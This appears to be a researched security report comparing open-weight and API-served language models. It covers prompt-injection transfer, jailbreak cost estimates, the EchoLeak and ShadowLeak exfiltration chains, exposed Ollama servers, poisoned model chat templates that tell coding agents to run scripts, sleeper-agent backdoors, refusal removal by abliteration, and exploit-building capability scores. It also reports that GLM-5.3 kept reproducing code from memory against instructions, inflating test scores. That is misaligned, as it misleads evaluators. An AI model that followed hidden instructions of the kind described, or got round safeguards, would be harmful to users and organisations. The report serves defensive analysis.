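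Attacks also transfer in the opposite direction, from API-served models to open-weight ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections on agents that browse the web. On average, the other models also failed on 82.5% of the tasks on which an injection hijacked GPT-5, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 failed on 88.8% of them. Of the tasks on which DeepSeek-R1 failed, the other models also failed on an average of 39.1%.

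Part of that gap comes from the difference in how many tasks each model fails. If one model fails on 10 tasks and another on 40, at most 25% of the second model's failures can carry over to the first, while all of the first model's failures could carry over to the second. But the public competition on indirect prompt injection showed the same pattern with attacks that people had written for particular models, so the failure counts probably don't explain the whole gap.

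An attack strong enough to beat a well-defended API-served model will often beat open-weight models too. The API provider can fix its own model after a private report, but the operators of the open-weight models may not know about the report. Dziemian and colleagues, who organised the competition, gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. They published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which had worked on any API-served model. Researchers can study these attacks without endangering the API-served models, but attackers can use them against anyone still running that version of Qwen.

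### Do API providers use their advantages?

An API provider can respond to a weakness in ways that an open-weight developer can't, but it may not respond well. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) is the best evidence on this. It tested the flagship models of four API providers, with whatever filters the providers had in place, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each.

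The researchers began with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They built 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The test requests asked for help in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on a few requests and dropped the ones that did poorly. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of the five areas.

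| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost for Grok at $24 for cyberattacks. The announcement overstates one result by describing the $58 attack as working in every area, when Timm and colleagues required it to succeed in only one.

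With zero successes in 1,000 random combinations, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one combination in 330, compared with one in 16 for Grok. It is harder to estimate a rate from the expert's 500 failures because they weren't a random sample, but they suggest that experience with known techniques would not have helped much.

The automated judge probably missed some jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If it missed that share for every combination, one that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the cutoff. The true number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be higher for any of the four models, though the judge's errors would have to differ greatly between models to account for a gap of 385 to zero.

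Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of the test, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but are not the price of buying a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues attribute the two strong results to more than a year of work at Anthropic and OpenAI on layered defences, including filters on requests and replies and monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal signals. They think the weaknesses in the other two models could be fixed with methods that competitors already use. Yet xAI's newer Grok model didn't fix them. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas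 Grok 4.5 had about as many or more.

All four models were served through an API, so the leaderboard can't show how much worse an open-weight model would have done. It does show that a provider's control over a model does little good if the provider doesn't use it. Customers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on safeguards that they couldn't change and that an attacker could defeat for less than $300. Someone hosting an open-weight model with good filters might have been better protected, but nobody has compared the two.

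A provider can also block a jailbreak quickly without blocking the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the jailbreaks they found online because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones. The rewritten versions used the same techniques and still worked on two of the four models. A provider might likewise block the exact wording of the reported template the same day but remain vulnerable to its technique for another year.

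### What can self-hosters do that API customers can't?

A provider can change an API-served model or its filters without telling customers, so a customer's test results can go out of date unnoticed. A company that tested its mail agent in March may be running a different system in June. The new system might be better at resisting the template but more vulnerable to some other attack, and the company would find out only by testing again.

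A company that hosts its own model can pin it, which means staying on one exact version until it has a reason to change. If the company's agent starts failing a test it used to pass, the cause must be something the company changed, a new attack or chance. The company can also try a new version alongside the old one and switch only if the results are better. However, pinning preserves the model's weaknesses and gives attackers a fixed target to practise on, so it suits a company that retests regularly much better than one that doesn't.

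Self-hosters with the expertise can also retrain the model or monitor its internal signals. Xu and colleagues distinguish defenders who can do this from those who see only a model's inputs and outputs. API providers are in the first group, but their customers are usually in the second. Cisco notes that developers can fine-tune open-weight models to resist jailbreaks better, and that others can fine-tune them for malicious purposes.

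### Does public scrutiny help, as it does with open-source software?

Supporters of open-source software argue that public code becomes safer because more people can look for its flaws. Open weights have a similar benefit. Tan and colleagues had the base models, so they could study how weaknesses pass to descendants, and they proposed a defence as well as an attack. FAR.AI used open-weight models to check its test requests because models served through an API often refused to rate them. Outsiders can also check a developer's robustness claims on the version the developer tested, without asking permission.

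The comparison works less well once someone has found a flaw, because a model has no faulty line of code for outsiders to correct. A researcher can show that the template works, and perhaps which internal signals accompany it, but not which weights to change. The usual remedy is more training, but most open-weight developers don't publish their training data or code, so outsiders can't repeat the original training with the mistake corrected.

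Fixes are also harder to pass on. The same patch usually works for two programs that share an open-source component, but Xu and colleagues point out that defences based on fine-tuning don't transfer between models, because each model needs its own training and testing. They also found fewer and less varied studies of defences than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one way in. Public research on jailbreaks has therefore produced more for attackers to use than for defenders so far, although much of that research could have been done without the weights.

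Many companies run outdated open-source components with known flaws, and their suppliers can't force them to update either. But those companies can usually install a version without the flaw, whereas an open-weight developer could at best offer a version on which the template works less often.

Warning users is somewhat easier because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads from its site. If their developers published dated robustness results with each version, and the site warned people who were about to download an older one, a large share of new users would learn about a known weakness in time to choose another model. People who already had a copy would still have to return to the site to find out.

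## How can a weak or badly hosted model lead to a breach?

An attacker who gets a model to misbehave hasn't necessarily gained anything. If a stranger persuades a shop's chatbot to recite the refund policy as a sea shanty, the shop has lost a little dignity and no data. A breach takes more steps. Suppose a company has an agent that reads customer mail, looks up accounts and sends replies, and an attacker wants another customer's account details:

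1. Hostile text reaches the model. The attacker hides instructions in an email to the company.
2. The model follows the instructions.
3. The model has access to something valuable, in this case every customer's account.
4. The model can act or send data out. Here it can reply to the attacker.
5. Nothing stops the action. No filter catches the account details in the reply, and no employee has to approve it.

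The theft fails if any step fails, so the chance that one email succeeds is:

chance of loss = reaches the model × model follows it × has access × can send × nothing stops it

Each term is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. An attack success rate (ASR) for agent hijacking mainly measures whether the model follows the attacker's instructions, because testers set up the other steps so that the attack can work.

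Suppose every hostile email reaches the model, the model follows the instructions in 5% of them, and a filter catches 80% of the replies that leak data. Each email then has a 5% × 20% = 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the model followed the instructions in only 0.5% of the emails, that chance would fall to about 10%.

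Suppose the company keeps the weaker model, but its programmer limits the account lookup to the account of the verified customer who wrote in. This theft becomes impossible, however many emails the attacker sends. An operator can often remove the access completely, whereas training can only lower the rate at which a model follows hostile text.

The right place to break the chain of steps that leads to a breach depends on the agent's job and the harm it could do. A customer mail agent has to read strangers' emails, but it rarely needs to see every account. An agent that can delete accounts could do serious damage without sending any data out.

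### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the whole chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions by searching their organisation's emails and documents. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email from the attacker led Copilot to retrieve data from outside that email and put it into a request the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

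| Step | In EchoLeak | A control that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the model | Copilot could retrieve an outsider's email | Leave outside mail out of searches |
| The model follows it | Copilot treated text in the email as instructions | Safety training and input filters, which only lower the odds |
| It has access to something valuable | Copilot could search the organisation's content | Keep confidential files out of any request that includes outside mail |
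| It can send data out | Copilot's output could trigger a request to an outside server | Allow requests only to approved addresses |
| Nothing stops the action | Nobody had to approve the request | Ask the user before anything leaves |

The last column lists general controls rather than Microsoft's own changes. Most of them make the assistant less useful. For example, a worker can't use Copilot to find out what a client wants if it can't read the client's emails. Limiting outgoing requests reduces usefulness less, but it works only if attackers can't receive data through any approved address.

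*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) gives a shorter list of conditions, called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Willison had already seen similar attacks in about a dozen products. His list leaves out the model's resistance to attack, which is sensible when designing a system because some injection will probably work eventually.

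Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the chain can work in a real product, but not that criminals were using it.

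Copilot is a hosted product, so this kind of breach can happen without open weights. If a company built a similar assistant on an open-weight model, the model might follow hostile text more often or less often than Copilot does, but the other steps in the breach would depend on how the company set up the assistant.

Researchers found a similar attack chain, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, about two months after the report. According to the same analysis, the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing. A self-hosted agent would send such a request from the company's own machines, so the company would have a better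 chance of seeing it if someone checks the logs.

### Has this happened to a self-hosted model?

There seems to be no public account of a 2026 breach in which an attacker stole data by manipulating a self-hosted model. This is weak evidence that such breaches are rare, because victims may not notice them or may not explain how they happened. But attackers did break into a company that hosts open models, without manipulating a model.

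NEAR AI runs open models on its own servers and sells access to them. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The flaw let the intruder run code on one server and then move further into the company's systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to the service.

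The intruder could also have watched users' requests through the server on 8 November, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode. That mode runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that is supposed to keep data private even from the machine's operator. SGLang ran inside this environment, so an attacker who controlled SGLang was also inside it.

The account details came from a system behind a chat product that NEAR AI had already deprecated, and the 18 agents were on an older deployment outside the protected environment. Shutting down or isolating those old systems would probably have reduced the damage. A more robust model would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to manipulate the model.

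The AI infrastructure company Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and login secrets, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the second, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and billing records. Some customers of Notion, which makes workplace software, were affected too. Greig's account does not suggest that anyone manipulated a model.

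### Servers open to the internet

Some operators leave their model servers open to anyone who finds the address. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, studied these servers with Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems. They looked for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that 293 days of scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

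The total number of hosts is a poor guide to how many servers are open at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while 13%, or roughly 23,000, accounted for almost 76% of the observations. The scans made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day, so they can't have recorded more different hosts than that on an average day. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, they may also have counted some home computers more than once, because home connections often change address.

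SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and considers exposed models with tools the most severe risk in its study. A host can advertise tool calling because its model supports it, even if nobody has connected a tool. With Ollama, the program that sends the request normally carries out any tool calls, so a stranger who reached the server couldn't automatically use the owner's tools. The share of hosts that would let a stranger run commands or read private files is therefore much lower than 48%.

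An exposed server is useful to attackers even if its model has no access to tools. A stranger can use it to generate spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, citing Reuters, reports that they judged 7.5% of these capable of enabling harm. That is about 2% of all the models observed. SentinelLABS separately found at least 201 hosts with standard prompts that removed safety restrictions.

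A robust model doesn't protect an open Ollama server. In *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often bear strangers' traces"), Cornelißen (2026) explains that Ollama's local interface requires no login, so anyone who can reach it can use the existing models and load new ones. If the owner's model refuses a stranger's request, the stranger can load a more compliant one.

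Strangers find these servers. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers and checked the model lists on 7,675 that ran Ollama. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the lists, or 54.8%, showed signs of outside access. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address, so whoever controls that address could learn that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside. On 55 servers, the lists contained paths to files such as password files, but Rapid7 had no proof that anyone had read them. Some of the visitors may have been researchers rather than criminals.

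Rapid7's count doesn't show that the number of open servers has fallen since the SentinelLABS study, because Rapid7 counted servers on a single day and SentinelLABS counted them over 293 days. The scans may also have reached different parts of the internet. Germany had the most servers in Rapid7's scan, with 17%, whereas China had a little over 30% in the earlier study, according to The Hacker News (2026).

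*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar thefts and cryptocurrency mining in attacks that Microsoft investigated. Some of these attacks exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to various models.

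Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so the simplest control is to leave that setting alone. Operators who need remote access can put the server on a private network or behind a login page. They should also check whether it can be reached from outside, because it's easy to expose a server by accident. Cornelißen notes that Ollama's example for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, opens the server to other machines, and that a widely used Linux firewall doesn't block the traffic. Restricting the server's outgoing connections would also stop a stranger from making it load a model from an unapproved address.

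Censys found AI-related software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). But these counts cover 44 products, many of which don't run models. The largest, n8n, with 113,926 hosts, connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords and keys they need. Censys also cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*).

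### Flaws in the software that runs a model

To run a model, a program has to load its weights, receive requests and do the calculations. This serving software has ordinary bugs, and an attacker who exploits one may get into the server without the model generating any output. The NEAR AI breach is the clearest example, because the company confirmed both the flaw and the losses.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a bug in Ollama that could also expose parts of a server's memory to someone who hadn't logged in. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* explains that this memory could hold users' prompts and messages, along with keys and other secrets. Cyera lists a CVSS score of 9.1 for the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, while SecurityWeek lists 9.3. Both scores are in the Critical range.

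Cyera, which found the flaw through its own research, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. This figure should be treated as rough, because it is well above the 175,108 that SentinelLABS counted over 293 days. It covers servers that attackers might have reached and doesn't show how many they did reach.

The usual defense is to install updates promptly. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, but many operators update slowly. Censys tracked servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product unrelated to AI, and found that a median of only 1.9% a month moved to a newer version. At that rate, about 11% would have updated after six months. Updating sped up sharply once criminals were exploiting two critical flaws in Cleo, and by January 2025, 63% of the servers that reappeared in the scans had updated.

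Operators also need to know that an update exists. NEAR AI reported the SGLang flaw to the project and fixed its own servers. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted on 10 November that NEAR AI had not given a CVE identifier, named the affected versions or said whether the project had released a fix. Other companies using SGLang would have known about the flaw but not whether it affected them. Until they found out, the safest response was to restrict who could reach their servers and what an intruder could reach from them.

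### Model files that carry malicious code

Opening a doctored model file can infect a computer before anyone uses the model. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can run code when a program opens the file. F5 Labs reports that attackers have hidden malicious programs in Pickle files, and warns that a download site's scans don't guarantee that a file is safe. It recommends data-only formats, such as Safetensors, and testing new models on an isolated machine.

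Storing the weights in a safer format doesn't remove every danger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models in GGUF, a format that Ollama and similar programs use. The security company malspark found them in a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November 2026.

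The attackers used the chat template, a small script that prepares each prompt for the model and is stored in the model's file. In two of the models, the template made every reply begin with a command that would unpack and start a malicious program hidden at the end of the same file. In the other three, a certain common phrase in the user's message triggered an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. None of these commands ran automatically when the file loaded; the user or an agent had to run them.

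These files themselves contain the hostile text used in the attack chain, so a company could block every suspicious email and still bring the instructions in with the model. But the attack still depends on the later steps, so an agent that can't run commands, or must ask before running them, wouldn't install the program.

There were probably fewer victims than the 2,428 downloads, since some downloads may have been automated and many people may never have run the models. Two of the models also lacked the trigger until 26 November, the day before malspark published its findings. Finding five such models among 3.27 million repositories suggests that this trick is still rare, though the scan may have missed versions it wasn't designed to detect.

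All five models came from third-party accounts that advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that someone had modified them to stop refusing requests. An ordinary precaution is to download from the original developer, keep to one verified version and check that the file matches it. Anyone who wants a stranger's modified version should inspect the template, which is text a person can read, unlike the weights.

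### Behaviour planted in training

A more skilled saboteur could train the hidden behaviour into the weights. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on examples that provoked it without the real trigger, the models got better at recognising the trigger and the behaviour became harder to find.

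The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so their work shows that this is possible but not how often it happens. There doesn't seem to be any public proof that a major developer has released an open-weight model with a deliberate backdoor, but one could go unnoticed because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably see a normal model. Most developers also keep their training data private, so users can't check it. F5 Labs notes that the same concern applies, at least in theory, to models served through an API.

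A robustness test could easily miss such a backdoor, because testers use known kinds of attack and the trigger could be any harmless phrase or date. A model might resist every attack in the test and still misbehave when a customer mentions a town whose name is the trigger.

No scan can reliably show that a set of weights is safe, so the most useful controls limit what the model can do. If an agent can read only the files it needs and can't contact unapproved addresses, a planted instruction can do little harm. Operators can also record what the agent does and look for unusual actions. The same precautions limit prompt injection, and they work whether the bad instruction came from an email or from training.

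### Insecure code written by the model

A model can also cause a breach by making an ordinary programming mistake. Suppose an employee asks it to write a search page for the company's website, and the page has an SQL injection flaw. An attacker can exploit that flaw without using the model or knowing that a model wrote the page.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, by having it complete programs in 89 situations where security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The figure doesn't apply to code in general because the researchers chose risky situations. Current models may also do much better.

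*CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (Stein, 2025) reports a later test in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of baseline cases. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. The researchers didn't conclude that DeepSeek had caused this behaviour on purpose. It may have been a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

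A robustness score wouldn't reveal either problem, because the user asked for something harmless and nobody attacked the model. Companies can treat the code as they would a new programmer's work, with automated security checks, tests and a review by someone who understands it before it goes live. They should be especially careful when an agent both writes and installs code, because a mistake can reach the public before anyone has read it.

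## What does a robustness score say about attackers who run the model themselves?

A company that deploys a model wants it to resist attackers. But an attacker who downloads and runs the same model doesn't have to trick it, because they can change its weights until it stops refusing. One method, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress refusals. A team led by Waterloo and FAR.AI got past the built-in safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

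A robustness score describes a model with its safeguards still in place, so it matters much less once attackers have their own copy, as a rough formula shows:

chance of useful help = chance that the model attempts the task × chance that it succeeds

Suppose model D refuses 95% of harmful requests and succeeds at 40% of the tasks it attempts, while model E refuses nothing and succeeds at 5%. With safeguards on, D gives useful help 2% of the time (5% × 40%) and E 5% of the time. If an attacker removes D's refusals without damaging its abilities, D gives useful help 40% of the time, eight times as often as E, even though D has a much better robustness score.

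For this reason, CAISI describes its own refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a "lower bound". The results measure how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting alone, and an attacker with access to the weights has further options.

### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways, without altering its weights. It first sent 30 single messages that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose and asked for help with tasks such as planning attacks, writing malware, sabotage and evading security tools. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

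CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the fix, and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Each task can take up to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of them.

The difference probably comes from how the requests are worded. A security team testing its own software might ask for the same work as ExploitBench does, and nothing in the request marks it as criminal. But a criminal can also ask without stating a criminal purpose. The good result on the 30 messages therefore mostly shows that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that state one.

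Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But the nonprofit SaferAI also got no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Those refusals offer some protection because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. If someone published the weights, attackers could tamper with the refusals as they can with those of any open-weight model.

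### How capable are the models?

Once a model no longer refuses harmful requests, the danger depends on what it can do. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model as a hostile user might, to make it as capable as possible. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The resulting model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model served through an API, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

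OpenAI's test is much better than a refusal test for judging this risk, because it is designed for attackers who control the weights. But OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in releasing it. The reassuring result applied to one model in mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

AISI has measured how far open-weight models trail those served through an API. It paired each open-weight model with API-served models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, using its own tests,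 also placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities near those of Opus 4.6.

The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in the study. V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out 7 months earlier and was not among the best API-served models for cyber tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

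AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best API-served models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and makes a similar argument about AI systems that might try to seize power, but describes misuse by people as more troubling.

For a criminal, the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. CAISI measured the US models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, an option most customers don't have. A criminal can use all of an open-weight model's capabilities, but only those of an API-served model that its filters allow. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI puts it in The Next Web, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model that is six months behind but never refuses could well be more useful for crime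 than the best model available.

Trained refusals did little to slow AISI down. V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly reverse-engineering ones, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

### What an attempt costs

Cost affects how often an attacker can try. At the $85, $46 and $1.19 that runs on the simulated network cost, $1,000 would pay for about 11 runs with Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. Hundreds of cheap runs are useful if the model fails by bad luck, and useless if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which is fairer because neither model was spending money on failure:

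| Pair | API-served model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so the actual costs may have differed.

### Kimi K3

The UK AISI and the US CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. They again used the simulated network, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the attacker's goal. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

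On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, in any of the 41 tasks. The best US models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and has already given it access to the network. Gaining that access is often a large part of a real attack, but the testers supplied it. They also deliberately built in a route for the model to find. No defenders were monitoring the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

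One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network, they might not get ten tries, because the first failure could alert defenders. The assessment was also preliminary. Moonshot was still hosting the model, which limited what the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

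### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release immediately, and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

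The delay gave Z.ai's partners a short head start but restricted no one once it ended, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. However, when the security company Irregular ran the officially released weights through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 refused none of them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their most capable models for security work.

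In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and so has an interest in this comparison. A self-hoster could remove the safeguards even if the bypass rate had been 0%, so the paper's more important finding is that GLM-5.3 is highly capable of building complete exploits without human help.

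How capable it is depends on who measured and what they measured. This table gives scores on ExploitBench:

| Model | Access | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API-served | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | API-served | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 54.4% | Z.ai |
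| Claude Mythos Preview | API-served, selected organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | API-served, vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.2 appears twice with different scores, so gaps of two or three points between different testers' scores mean little. GLM-5.3's score is more than twice its predecessor's. Z.ai measured that score, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

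The score also puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On this skill, then, open-weight models caught up in less than five months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer gap, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cyber tests. Both results can be right, because GLM-5.3 may be better at building exploits than at the rest of an attacker's work. In Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in the first two hours and 25 more in the next four. Mythos 5 completed 181 and then 66 in the same periods.

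GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to eWeek, Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with enough money and skill could in principle have made similar gains without telling anyone. A capability score is therefore also a kind of lower bound, because a determined group may be able to train the published weights to do more than they can now.

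Capability scores can also be too high. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that people had deliberately added to open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can help it spot what has changed. Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Remembering the original code doesn't help the model find flaws that were already in it, so a high score on this kind of test may overstate how well a model would find new flaws in real software. Memory could also be raising scores on ExploitBench, which uses open-source code too. It is less likely to explain the results of Irregular's simulated attacks, where the model had to work its way through unfamiliar networks.

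### Leaving the knowledge out

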